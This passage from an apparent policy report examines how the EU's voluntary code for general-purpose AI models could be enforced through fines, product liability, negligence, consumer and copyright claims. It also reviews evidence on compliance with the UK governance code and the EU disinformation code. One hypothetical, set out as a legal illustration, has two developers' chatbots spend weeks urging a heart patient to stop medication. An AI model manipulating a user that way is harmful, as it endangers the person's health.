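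A developer would find it harder than the French banks did to bring a challenge through a national court. The banks could challenge an announcement by a French supervisor, but the Commission alone enforces the duties on general-purpose models. The question would be more likely to reach a national court in a private lawsuit whose outcome depended on the code.

The judges would probably examine legal objections to the code more closely than technical ones, however the case reached them. They would decide for themselves whether the code goes beyond Articles 53 and 55, because that is a question of law. In *Kotnik* the court allowed the Commission wide discretion over complex economic and social assessments, and it would probably defer in the same way on technical judgements, such as whether the code's methods for testing a model are good enough.

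## Legal routes for using the AI code against a developer

To use the AI code against a developer, a claimant or regulator has to tie it to a binding duty. Six kinds of claim might allow this, but most are untried. By early December 2026, no court was known to have decided a case based on the AI code. European courts have ruled on AI and copyright, but several of the decisions on opt-outs predate the code, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI and copyright litigation in the EU and the UK*. How judges would treat the code in most of these claims is therefore uncertain.

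| Claim | Who can bring it | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the AI Act | The Commission | A fine, or changes to a model, including its withdrawal |
| Defective product | An injured individual | Compensation |
| Negligence | Anyone who can recover the loss under national law | Compensation |
| Misleading commercial practice | Consumer groups, competitors or public authorities, depending on the country | An order to stop, and sometimes compensation for consumers |
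| Copyright infringement | The rightsholder | An order to stop, and usually compensation |
| Unfair or deceptive practice in the United States | State attorneys general and, in some states, private claimants | Court orders and often financial penalties |

### A fine from the Commission

Only the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model under the AI Act, but others can prompt it to act. National market surveillance authorities can ask it to use its powers, and a scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a reference site on the Act. Companies that build AI systems on somebody else's model, known as downstream providers, also have the right to complain under Article 89(2).

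The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires a complainant to identify itself, show that it qualifies as a downstream provider, and supply enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. Downstream providers, but not ordinary users, can use the channel to complain about any of the duties in Articles 53 to 55, including the evaluation of models with systemic risk. The Commission promises to examine complaints in confidence but does not promise to open an investigation.

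A downstream provider will know whether a developer answered its questions, though it will seldom know how the developer tested its model. Signatories have 14 days to respond to requests for information, according to the law firm William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Suppose a medical software company asks a signatory about a model's limitations and hears nothing for two months. Article 53 sets no deadline for replies, so the company would cite the code as evidence that two months is too long. The developer might respond that its published documents already answered the question, or that the request sought trade secrets.

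The Commission can use the code to help prove both the breach and the intention or negligence that a fine requires. The code suggests what the Act's vaguer terms require, and a company that signed it can hardly claim to have been unaware of a measure it recommends. Under Article 89(1), the AI Office may also monitor adherence to approved codes (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 89*), so it can legitimately ask a developer about missed measures.

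Before deciding on a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its response. The provider could argue that the Act does not require the missing measure, or that another measure serves the same purpose. If that fails, it can appeal, but the court may increase the fine.

Under Article 93, a provider whose model poses a systemic risk can settle by offering commitments to reduce that risk, and the Commission can make those commitments binding. A company that skipped a measure in the voluntary code could therefore become legally required to carry it out.

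### Compensation for a defective product

Somebody injured by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, the claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. The directive expressly covers software. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text said 9 December, and a correction in May 2026 changed it.)

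Only individuals have a right to compensation, although an insurer that has paid the victim can sue in the victim's place. The directive covers death, personal injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property and data, with exceptions for professional use. A person whose only harm is money lost by following a chatbot's investment advice cannot claim under it. A developer can be liable even if another company sold the product, because the directive applies to the manufacturer of a defective component that the seller built in.

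A court must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it does not comply with mandatory safety requirements intended to protect against the risk of the damage suffered. The AI code is voluntary, so breaching it does not trigger this presumption and is at most evidence. To trigger it, the claimant would have to use the code to show that the developer broke Article 55 of the AI Act, which is mandatory, and then persuade the court that Article 55 is a product safety requirement intended to protect against that risk.

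The second step would be difficult because Article 55 concerns systemic risk, and the developer would argue that the legislature had large-scale harm in mind, not one user's injury. The claimant could reply that the Act's definition of systemic risk, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes negative effects on public health and safety.

The developer could also argue that a missed evaluation is a failing in its own conduct, whereas the directive's test is whether the product complies. This argument is good for evaluations but weaker for cybersecurity, which is partly a property of the product and is specifically mentioned in the directive among the relevant safety requirements.

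Even without the presumption, the court must consider all the circumstances when it decides how much safety people are entitled to expect, and the code could be one of them. The code may be more useful for finding documents. Once a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the developer must disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets and keep the request proportionate. If it doesn't, the court presumes a defect.

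A claimant suing a signatory would know to ask for its risk framework and its report on the model, since the code calls for both. A non-signatory's gap analysis could reveal more, because it may list every recommended measure the company did not take.

The directive also helps claimants who face excessive difficulties in proving their case because a product is technically complex, as a large AI model is. They need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Proof that the developer skipped the test designed to find such a defect might be enough to meet that standard.

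The developer may rebut any of these presumptions, and it also has separate defences. It is not liable if the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements, but the code would not count as a legal requirement. It is also generally not liable if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence would probably fail if an evaluation recommended in the code would have revealed the problem. The test is objective, so a developer with an expert safety team is no worse off than an ignorant competitor, unlike the better-informed employers in *Baker*.

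### Negligence under national law

The Product Liability Directive does not affect any right to sue on other grounds under national law. That matters most to companies, and to individuals whose losses the directive does not cover. National rules differ, but a claimant usually has to prove fault, damage and a causal link. German law also allows claims for breach of a statute meant to protect individuals, so a German court might have to decide whether the AI Act's duties on model providers have that purpose.

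The code would serve as evidence of what a careful developer does. *Grimaldi* suggests that judges in EU countries should at least consider it, and an English court could treat it as good practice even though the AI Act does not apply in Britain. A developer's signature is less important here, because the duty to take care applies whether or not it signed. But a developer that promised to take a measure would find it hard to argue later that the measure was impractical.

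Many claims would probably fail on causation. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write malware that shuts down a factory, and the owner proves that the developer skipped the code's tests for cyberattack capabilities. The owner must still show that the tests would have revealed the danger and that the developer would have restricted the model as a result. The developer could also argue that the criminal would have used another model.

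In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have allowed courts, under certain conditions, to presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and what an AI system did. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. The Product Liability Directive also contains a presumption of causation, but the factory owner cannot use it because only individuals can claim under it.

### Misleading consumers about compliance

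A developer that signs the AI code can become liable for what it tells its customers about it. Article 6(2)(b) of the European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) applies to companies that break a code of conduct they claim to follow. The claimant has to establish four things:

1. The company undertook to be bound by the code and did not comply with a commitment in it.
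2. The commitment was firm, not aspirational, and it is possible to verify whether the company kept it.
3. The company indicated in a commercial practice, such as an advertisement, that it was bound by the code.
4. This was likely to make an average consumer take a decision, such as buying a subscription, that they would not otherwise have taken.

The AI code seems to meet the directive's definition of a code of conduct, which covers rules that traders undertake to be bound by and that no member state's law imposes. A developer might argue that signing did not bind it, since the Commission describes signing only as a signal of intent to adhere. That argument is reasonable, but it would sound odd from a company whose website assured customers that it complied.

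Some commitments in the code are much firmer than others. It is easy to check whether a developer replied within 14 days, but few consumers would care. They are more likely to care about the Safety and Security chapter, but there each developer writes its own risk framework, and it is harder to say exactly what the developer promised.

The third requirement excludes much of what developers publish. According to a recital, the directive does not address communications that are mainly for other purposes, such as annual reports and corporate promotional literature. Appearing on the Commission's list of signatories, or announcing its signature in a blog post for policymakers, would probably not make a company liable. A claim of compliance on the page where people buy subscriptions carries far more legal risk. But the developer could still argue that hardly anyone chooses a chatbot because its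 maker signed a code on systemic risk.

Each country must allow people or organisations with a legitimate interest, including competitors, to challenge a company's unfair practice in court or before a public authority. The court or authority can order the company to stop, even without proof that anyone lost money or that the company was negligent. It can also demand evidence for the company's factual claims and treat them as false if the evidence is missing or inadequate. This would help a consumer group that has no access to a developer's test results. Since May 2022, consumers harmed by an unfair practice have also been entitled to remedies such as compensation.

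Non-signatories are less exposed to these rules if they are honest. Annex I of the same law, Directive 2005/29/EC, prohibits a company from falsely claiming to have signed a code, even if the claim influenced nobody. A developer that signed only one chapter of the AI code but advertised itself as a signatory to all of it might break this rule. Article 6(1) prohibits misleading statements about a product's risks or test results, even where no code exists.

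### Copyright claims

In a copyright case, the claimant must show that the developer copied a protected work, or made it available to the public, without permission. The developer can respond that an exception allowed this. Following the code is not a defence in itself, because adherence "does not constitute compliance" with EU copyright law, according to a recital in the code's Copyright chapter (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu). Rightsholders can therefore still sue signatories, as the law firm William Fry points out.

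The code is most likely to matter in disputes about text and data mining, the automated analysis of large quantities of material. EU law allows copying for this purpose unless the rightsholder has opted out, generally in machine-readable form for online material. Courts have disagreed about what counts as machine-readable. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) describes a 2024 ruling in Amsterdam that automated systems must in practice be able to detect and process the opt-out. But in October 2025 a Danish court accepted that a ban in a policy on an ordinary web page could be enough.

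In December 2025 an appeal court in Hamburg ruled against Robert Kneschke, a photographer who had sued LAION, a non-profit that compiles image datasets. The court held that an opt-out is valid only if software can interpret it and automatically leave the material alone. The plain-language terms of the website that carried his photographs did not meet this standard in 2021. They might meet it today, because the court judged readability by the technology of the time, and language models can now interpret such terms. The case is pending at Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V.*

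The code could make some of these disputes easier to settle. Signatories promise to respect robots.txt, a file that gives a website's instructions to crawlers, and other machine-readable signals. At the time of the Hamburg ruling, the Commission was consulting on a list of generally agreed signals. A signatory that ignored a listed signal would find it hard to deny that its crawler could read it. A developer could also use the list against a rightsholder who had opted out in an unusual way, although the list would not bind the court.

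A claimant has less need of the code when a model repeats protected text. *Germany delivers landmark copyright ruling against OpenAI* (2025), by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, reported that the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in November 2025 in a case about song lyrics. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, had brought the case. San Miguel stressed in *GEMA v OpenAI* that this was a first-instance ruling. The code calls on signatories to install safeguards against such copying, but a claimant who can point to the lyrics in a chatbot's answer does not have to prove that the safeguards were poor. The developer might cite good safeguards in its defence if the court considers fault when setting damages.

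*Like Company v Google* is the first case on generative AI before the Court of Justice of the European Union. Like Company, which runs Hungarian web portals, complains that Google's Gemini chatbot reproduced its articles in answers between June 2023 and May 2024. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised that a chatbot that retrieves and reuses press articles in real time can infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances (Court press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026).

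In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) advised the Court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the articles in the case. He discussed training anyway, but warned that some of his views on hypothetical matters were provisional. If the Court follows his advice, it will leave open the issue on which the Copyright chapter would be most useful. The code is also poor evidence of what Google should have done in this case, because the disputed answers are more than a year older than the code.

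### American claims about safety promises

In the United States, state attorneys general can sue companies that deceive consumers. Some states also let private claimants sue, though under California's unfair competition law they must have lost money or property. The claimant generally has to show at least that the developer's public statements about safety were likely to mislead customers.

An attorney general could use the AI code against a developer that signed it. American courts often dismiss vague boasts as "puffery" that no reasonable customer would rely on, and a developer might argue that the word "safe" is puffery. A public commitment to run particular tests is more specific, and a court can compare it with what the developer did. The developer would reply that it made the commitment to European regulators and that American customers never relied on it. That reply would be less convincing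 if the developer had advertised the commitment on a website for customers everywhere.

A developer that had kept its commitments could cite the code in its own defence, as evidence of responsible conduct.

### Two developers that skip the same evaluation

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, launch chatbots in the EU in January 2027, each built on its own model with systemic risk. Alder has signed the Safety and Security chapter and says on its subscription page that it complies with the code. Birch has not signed and does not mention the code to customers. The code calls for developers to evaluate whether a model can manipulate people, but neither company does so. Each chatbot then spends weeks encouraging a subscriber to stop taking heart medicine, and the subscriber stops and ends up in hospital.

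In a Commission investigation, both companies would be held to the same duty under Article 55 to evaluate their models. The AI Office could spot Alder's omission by comparing Alder's model report with the code. Birch should have explained its approach through the Commission's channel for non-signatories. Alder cannot rely on the code for a measure it ignored, so both companies would need to show that what they did instead was adequate.

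Negligence would be easier to prove against Alder, because it had promised to do the evaluation. Birch might say that it honestly thought the evaluation was unnecessary, but a gap analysis that recorded the omission would at least show that Birch knew about it. If the Commission fined both, only Alder could ask for credit for commitments it had kept.

The two patients would have nearly the same claim for a defective product. Each could argue that the missing evaluation breached Article 55 and that the court should therefore presume a defect, but the developer would answer that the article concerns large-scale manipulation. The patients would do better to rely on the conversations, because a chatbot that urges a heart patient to give up medicine is less safe than people are entitled to expect, however its maker tested it. The missing evaluation would mainly weaken a defence that nobody could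 have discovered the defect. Alder's patient would have a small advantage, because the court must consider how the company presented the product, including what it wrote on the subscription page.

The signature matters most in a claim for misleading consumers. A consumer group could sue Alder before anyone fell ill, since it would not have to prove any loss. Alder would argue that it had made no firm commitment to run this test, because the code let it choose its own, and that nobody subscribed because of the code. Birch could not be liable for breaking a code it never claimed to follow, but it could be liable if its own page had falsely said that it tested for manipulation. Alder would probably have avoided the claim too if it had signed the code but not mentioned it on the subscription page, so a cautious lawyer might advise a developer to sign the code but keep it out of its advertising.

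## Audits of what companies report under a code

Few disputes about codes reach court, so much of the evidence on whether companies follow them comes from the companies' own reports. Researchers have compared such reports with two codes in particular. The UK Corporate Governance Code is the longest-studied example of "comply or explain", which requires a company to either follow a code or publicly explain why not. The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation is the most similar to the AI code, because technology companies signed it voluntarily and the EU later tied it to a statute.

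### Departures that companies did not explain

The UK Corporate Governance Code describes good practice for the boards of listed companies, such as having different people as chair and chief executive. It descends from a code that a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury wrote in 1992. Companies do not have to follow its provisions, but the Listing Rules require them to disclose and explain any departure, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *FRC report on improving comply or explain reporting* (2021). Shareholders, not a regulator, decide whether the reasons are good enough.

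Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010), in *Corporate governance in the UK*, examined how 245 non-financial companies used this freedom between 1998 and 2004, when an earlier edition called the Combined Code was in force. The companies were all in the FTSE 350, an index of large companies on the London Stock Exchange. Their working paper, *Corporate Governance in the UK* (Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno, 2005), gives the details. They checked 1,286 annual reports against eight provisions and found that companies complied in 8,712 of 10,288 cases, or 85%. Average compliance with a provision rose from 77% at the start of the period to 91% at the end.

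The economists then sorted the departures by whether the company gave no explanation, a general one, or a specific one that mentioned checkable facts about the company. Reuters gave a general explanation in 1999 when it wrote that it had no senior independent director because it considered the appointment "unnecessary at present". GlaxoSmithKline gave a specific one in 2002, saying it kept its directors on contracts longer than the recommended one year partly because the terms protected its intellectual property after they left.

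On average, companies gave no explanation for 17% of departures from the code, although they were obliged to give one. For a typical provision, about two departures in ten had no explanation, six had a general one and two had a specific one. These figures may overstate how well companies explained themselves, because the economists counted any specific reason as a good one without asking whether it made business sense. They also found some inaccurate explanations.

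Most companies that didn't comply repeated the same explanation year after year until they began to comply. Supporters of comply or explain argue that it lets a company adapt its governance to its circumstances, but companies using it that way should have changed their explanations as their circumstances changed. When a company that had been complying stopped, it usually gave no reason. The economists found only one such company that gave a specific reason for a departure that wasn't temporary.

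The Commission is a more demanding reader, so a sentence like the one from Reuters should not be enough to explain an AI provider's departure from the AI code. But the governance code also formally required explanations, and companies ignored that requirement for years because their readers rarely insisted on it.

### What investors did with the explanations

Investors could have profited from reading the explanations more closely. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues compared shares in companies that complied fully or gave specific explanations with shares in companies that gave general explanations or none. The first group returned 5% a year more, and the gap exceeded 12% after adjusting for company size and for share price relative to book value. The economists took this as a sign that poor explanations often go with poor governance, and that investors had not noticed.

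The result warrants some caution because the economists did not adjust for momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising, and they acknowledged that it probably differed between the groups. The period was also short and included the end of the technology boom.

MacNeil and Li (2006), in *Comply or Explain*, asked whether a company's share price also influences its governance. They studied FTSE 100 companies with an established record of departing from the code and found a prima facie link between good share performance and investors' tolerance of departures. Investors seemed to rely on the share price because it was harder to judge whether a company's own arrangements were better than the code's. MacNeil and Li concluded that the benefits of flexibility were overstated and that company law could absorb the code.

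The working paper describes the supermarket chain Morrison, which fits this account. It departed from six of the eight provisions and had no non-executive directors, but shareholders apparently did not object while the business prospered. In 2004 it took over a rival, Safeway, and then issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history. Over the next year its shares did nearly 40% worse than the FTSE 100. Under pressure from shareholders, it appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005 and several more by September.

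A single case cannot establish a pattern, and a link found among companies that habitually fail to comply may not hold for others. Still, the evidence suggests a risk that the AI Office will accept a thin explanation from a developer whose models have caused no visible harm. The AI Office might not get a warning like the profit warning that allowed Morrison's shareholders to correct their mistake.

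### Compliance rates up to 2026

Companies now report very high compliance. The chairman of the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the regulator that publishes the governance code, said that 94% of companies complied with all of its provisions or all but one or two in 2014 (Hinks, 2015, *More scrutiny on the way for 'comply or explain'*). The accounting firm Grant Thornton's *FTSE 350 Boards Embrace Governance as Compliance Levels Climb* reports that 69% of 216 companies claimed full compliance in 2025, up from 65% a year earlier.

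The FRC reviews a sample of annual reports each year. Its *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025), which covered 100 randomly selected companies, found that 25 disclosed at least one departure from the code, down from 28 in the 2024 review, 63 in 2023 and 73 in 2022. Part of the fall comes from one provision, which asks companies to align executives' pension contributions with those of other staff. Many companies used to depart from it, but only three did in the 2025 sample.

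Departures then rose again. In November 2026, FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026) reported departures at 39 of 100 companies. If both samples were random, a gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in 30. But this was the first review under a new edition of the code, with special attention to small companies, which departed slightly more often. The most common departures concerned the chair's independence, how long the chair had served, and annual reviews of the board's performance.

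The FRC welcomed the increase as evidence that companies were using the code's flexibility. It had advised investors in guidance published in March 2026 that a well-reasoned departure from the code is not a governance failure (FRC, 2026). The guidance can hardly explain the rise among companies whose financial year ended in December 2025, because they had already run their boards for that year when it came out.

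The FRC's 2023 review found unexplained departures from the code and boilerplate explanations, according to FM magazine's *UK FRC*, and in 2026 the regulator again called the quality of explanations inconsistent. The code recommends that outsiders help to review a board's performance at least every three years. In the FRC's 2025 example of a weak explanation for not doing so, a company wrote only that it had used an anonymous internal questionnaire, which it considered sufficient. In the FRC's stronger version, the company states when the outside review was due, why repeated changes to the board would have made it less useful, what the company did instead, and when it will reconsider. A developer could use the same structure for an entry in a gap analysis.

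These figures miss any departure that a company conceals or fails to notice. HSF Kramer reported in 2021 that the FRC had found an unexpectedly high number of companies that claimed full compliance but could not demonstrate it in their reports. A reader can catch a false claim if another page of the report contradicts it, for example by showing that the chair has served for 12 years, but if the report omits the relevant fact, the company looks compliant. Actual compliance is therefore probably lower than reported.

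### Force or box-ticking

The high figures could mean that the code has force. No regulator can fine a company for departing from it, yet compliance with the provision on directors' contracts rose from 35% to 80% between 1998 and 2004. Directors have reason to want longer contracts and bigger pensions, so they probably would not have given these up without pressure.

Critics see the same figures as a sign of box-ticking, in which companies adopt whatever the code recommends to avoid an argument. A former investment manager writes in the Institute of Directors' *From principles to prosperity* that departing from any of the code's 41 provisions risks angering shareholders and the media, "so why bother?" Large index funds own shares in thousands of companies and have little time to study explanations. HSF Kramer's later note, *FRC guidance on comply or explain reporting*, mentions a similar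 concern that some investors prefer full compliance to an approach tailored to the company. Cheffins and Reddy (2022) argue in *Thirty Years and Done* that the code should be abolished, since much of it is now irrelevant and expectations of compliance have escalated.

The critics argue that shareholder pressure to comply with the code produces the appearance of good governance and not necessarily the substance. This criticism is consistent with the code having force. If a board adopts a provision that does not suit it because shareholders dislike departures, the code has influenced the board more than a comply-or-explain regime should.

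Reported compliance figures are more informative when the provision is specific. A director either has a one-year contract or does not, so compliance with that provision means a company is doing what the code recommends. Compliance with a broad principle is harder to assess. The governance code expects directors to promote the company's culture, for example, but the FRC complained in 2025 that most companies in its sample mentioned this without describing what their directors did. The AI code also contains both specific and broad commitments. A claim to answer customers' requests within 14 days would be informative, whereas a claim to assess systemic risks thoroughly would reveal little unless somebody examined the assessment.

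The reports also cannot show how much of the improvement the governance code caused, since companies might have shortened contracts anyway. Measuring the code's effect requires a comparison with conduct before the code or with companies it did not cover.

### The disinformation code and its first reports

The European Commission started the first Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018. Reviewers found it vague and complained that nobody could verify the platforms' claims, so the signatories adopted a much more detailed version in 2022. In *But did they really?*, Mündges and Park (2024) count 44 commitments in it, divided into 128 measures, on subjects including political advertising, fake accounts, researchers' access to data and cooperation with fact-checkers. Each company chooses which measures to sign. For most measures, the code specifies what the company must report, sometimes including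 figures for each EU country.

The reports were detailed enough to score. A team led by Mündges and Park analysed the first set, 859 pages that Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter (now X) published in early 2023. Two people independently assessed the response to each measure in the six parts of the code that deal with disinformation itself. They recorded whether the written answer or the data was missing or inadequate, and scored the response 1 (poor), 2 (adequate) or 3 (good). Mündges and Park settled any disagreements.

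| Company | Average score | Measures with gaps in the data | Measures with gaps in the written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.1 | 53% | 44% |
| TikTok | 2.0 | 50% | 43% |
| Meta | 2.0 | 65% | 52% |
| Microsoft | 1.9 | 59% | 54% |
| Twitter | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |

Some answers were long but irrelevant. In response to the code's question about tools to improve media literacy, Instagram described a campaign to teach young people about privacy settings and screen time. Meta wrote "we know this program is working" about its labels on false content, but supplied little evidence.

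These scores measure reporting, which is only part of what the companies promised. A platform's score could make its work with fact-checkers look better or worse than it was, depending on how fully the platform described that work. The reporting template was also new to the companies, so inexperience may explain some of the gaps.

That excuse is less convincing for Twitter, whose report had many empty sections and text that seemed to be copied from its website. The company left the code in May 2023 under its new owner, Elon Musk, and the European Commission reacted strongly, according to The Journal's *Major internet companies not doing enough to combat misinformation, report finds*. Twitter's report suggests that the company had stopped taking the code seriously before it left, which a regulator would have missed if it had only counted signatures.

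### Reports compared with the experience of outsiders

*Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Botan and Meyer, 2025) evaluates reports on seven services for the first half of 2024. It comes from the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers. Two reviewers for each service rated eight commitments, checking claims against other sources where they could. The observatory also surveyed 91 outside experts from 25 countries about the platforms' support for users, researchers and fact-checkers.

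| Company | Ratings of its reports on eight commitments | Experts on its support for fact-checkers | Experts on its support for researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 high, 4 partial, 2 low | Good | Good |
| Meta | 6 partial, 2 low | Good | Excellent |
| Microsoft | 8 low | Poor | Very poor |
| TikTok | 2 high, 6 partial | Very poor | Poor |

TikTok was the only company whose reports received no low ratings, yet the experts thought its support for fact-checkers was the worst. Meta's reports were mediocre, but researchers valued its help more than any other company's. Only Microsoft did badly on both measures, and Botan and Meyer caution that its services carry different risks from the other companies'.

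The contrast is less reliable than it looks in the table. The survey covered only four fact-checking agreements and two research collaborations with TikTok, compared with 36 and 17 for Meta's two services. Many respondents worked for organisations that receive or want help from the platforms. The reviewers' ratings were also not completely consistent. Botan and Meyer rate TikTok's reporting on media literacy as high in their summary but as partial in their detailed section on the same commitment.

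Botan (2026), in *Accountability in name only*, returned to the three commitments on fact-checkers. She called the platforms' approach "symbolic compliance" because they had signed agreements and described them in reports but gave fact-checkers little information about what happened to their work. A fact-checker who marked a post as false often could not find out whether the platform had labelled it or shown it to fewer people. This seriously limits self-reporting, because only the platform has the data needed to check its claims. AI developers have a similar advantage when they report the results of tests on their own models.

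Botan's article appeared in July 2026 but uses the earlier survey, so it cannot show whether the platforms improved after the code gained legal weight. It also rates Google as partial on two commitments that the 2025 summary rated as high.

### Commitments that companies dropped in 2025

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the statute behind the disinformation code, requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission endorsed the code under the DSA in February 2025, at the signatories' request, with effect from 1 July. Independent auditors now check every year whether signatories keep their commitments, and the code is a benchmark for deciding whether a platform has done enough to reduce risks under Article 35.

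Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compares the commitments that 11 services made under the EU's disinformation code in 2022 with the new list that the Commission published on 22 January 2025. The organisation, which is itself a signatory and campaigns for strong enforcement, counted 132 available measures. The average service had signed up to 77 of them in 2022 and kept 53, a cut of 31%.

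| Part of the code | Average measures signed, 2022 | Average measures signed, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 6.6 | 2.4 | −64% |
| Political advertising | 9.5 | 4.3 | −55% |
| Support for researchers | 7.5 | 3.5 | −52% |
| Placement of advertisements | 6.6 | 4.1 | −38% |
| Support for users | 10.0 | 6.7 | −33% |
| Monitoring of the code | 12.3 | 10.0 | −19% |
| Public website for reports | 14.0 | 12.3 | −12% |
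| Fake accounts and manipulation | 4.3 | 3.8 | −11% |
| Joint task-force | 6.0 | 5.7 | −5% |

The companies mostly kept the measures on running the code and dropped many that required them to fund or share information with others. Microsoft's three services each cut their commitments by more than half, TikTok by 37% and Facebook by 14%. All 11 services remained signatories, so a list of signatories would not have revealed these cuts.

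The companies' explanations resembled those in the British annual reports. Google wrote that the fact-checking measures were not "relevant, pertinent and practicable" for Search and YouTube, according to Democracy Reporting International's *Analysis of CoP Commitments* (2025). Google said it had other methods but did not identify them in the document. LinkedIn argued that fact-checking measures were disproportionate to its level of risk, although its own 2024 risk assessment had rated election misinformation a high risk.

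### Whether legal weight drove the companies away

The timing suggests that the prospect of audits led companies to withdraw from some commitments. LinkedIn cited "auditing challenges" when it withdrew from measures on media literacy and safe design, and complained that the terms were too vague. A company can tolerate a vague promise if nobody checks it, but an auditor has to decide what the promise means. Microsoft Advertising also withdrew from a measure that would have let third parties verify its reports.

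There were also other causes. On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, and the incoming American administration was hostile to EU rules on platforms. Yet Meta kept almost all its fact-checking commitments under the code, while reserving the right to reconsider. TikTok agreed to keep some of its own only if similar services did the same, so one company's departure could trigger another's regardless of the law.

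New EU rules on political advertising, due in October 2025, also gave companies a reason to leave that part of the code. Google and TikTok argued that the measures did not apply to them because they did not allow political advertisements. But excluding political advertising lowers the overall cut only from 31% to 28%, so political advertising explains little of the cut.

X's departure is weak evidence about the code's legal weight. X left two years before the audits began, soon after a change of owner, and had already filed an almost empty report. It still had to meet its duties under the DSA after leaving.

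A more favourable interpretation is that the companies dropped promises they had never kept, leaving a smaller code that more accurately reflected what they did. *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), by the European fact-checking network EFCSN, gives this some support. It says that some platforms that had ignored their commitments for years were now formally abandoning them while still presenting themselves as signatories. Microsoft fits this description, since its reports received low ratings on all eight commitments before it made the deepest cuts.

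Google is an exception. It gave up the measures on cooperating with fact-checkers and using their work, and Botan and Meyer's summary gave its reports high ratings on both. Google also gave up a working practice. In June 2025 it announced the end of a feature that displayed fact-checks in search results. By Google's own figures, the feature had produced more than 120 million views of fact-checks in the EU every six months, according to *Report September 2025* (2025) on the code's website.

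Leaving a commitment does not end a platform's duty under the DSA. According to Democracy Reporting International, a platform that declines a measure must show that its alternative is at least as effective, and the Commission may count an unexplained refusal against it. The companies apparently preferred this risk to an annual audit of a specific promise, and they were probably right if the Commission rarely asks for the explanation.

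Evidence from 2026 does not yet show whether compliance with the remaining commitments improved. The Commission published the platforms' first reports of the year without assessing their quality, and Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports* notes that such reports do not themselves prove compliance. Democracy Reporting International's *Report March 2026* (2026), also submitted under the code, described widespread inauthentic behaviour on TikTok, which had retained all its commitments on manipulation in 2025. This finding does not prove that TikTok broke them, since a platform can enforce its rules diligently and still miss many accounts, but it shows why a regulator needs evidence from outside the company.

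Signatories of the AI code would find it harder to drop a commitment quietly. They sign whole chapters, not individual measures, so to abandon its commitment to outside evaluation, a developer would have to leave the Safety and Security chapter or openly fall short of it. They also knew when they signed that the AI Act gave the code legal weight. But outsiders could score the platforms' reports only because those reports were public and followed a common template. The AI code's model reports go to the AI Office, and unless developers publish them in similar detail, nobody else will be able to score them in the same way.

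## Studies of conduct before and after a code gained or lost force

Comparing conduct before and after a code gained or lost legal force gives better evidence of the code's effects than companies' own reports do. Two such changes are well documented. In Britain, a code on children's data took full effect in September 2021. In the United States, the Supreme Court made binding sentencing guidelines for federal judges advisory in January 2005.

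### Britain's Children's Code

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, wrote the Age Appropriate Design Code, usually called the Children's Code, for online services that under-18s are likely to use. *Protecting children online* (2026), a note by the law firm DLA Piper, describes the code's 15 standards as flexible. One requires privacy settings to be high by default unless the company can demonstrate "a compelling reason" for a different setting, taking account of the child's best interests. Another has a similar rule for profiling, which means using data about people to predict their interests or behaviour.

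The code came into force on 2 September 2020 with a 12-month transition, according to the ICO's *MediaLab penalty notice* (2026). Section 127 of the Data Protection Act 2018, *Effect of codes issued under section 125(4)* (2018), gives it legal weight. Failure to follow the code "does not of itself" make anyone liable to legal proceedings, but a court must take into account any provision it considers relevant, as employment tribunals must with the Acas codes. The ICO must also consider the code when deciding whether a company has complied with the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *An analysis of the ICO’s Reddit decision and Ofcom’s comparable powers*.

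### 128 design changes on four companies' services

Wood (2024), in *Impact of regulation on children’s digital lives*, examined whether the code and other new laws had changed the services children use. He searched news reports and the websites of Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap for changes made between 2017 and early 2024 that were intended to improve children's privacy or safety. He logged the date and type of each change and any law the company mentioned. If one press release covered several changes, he counted each one separately.

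The total was 128, of which Meta announced 61, TikTok 31, Google 25 and Snap 11.

| Type of change | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings and permanent design features | Private accounts for teenagers | 63 |
| Tools that users or parents must switch on | Parental controls | 37 |
| Information | Privacy notices written for children | 21 |
| Support | Ways to report a problem | 7 |

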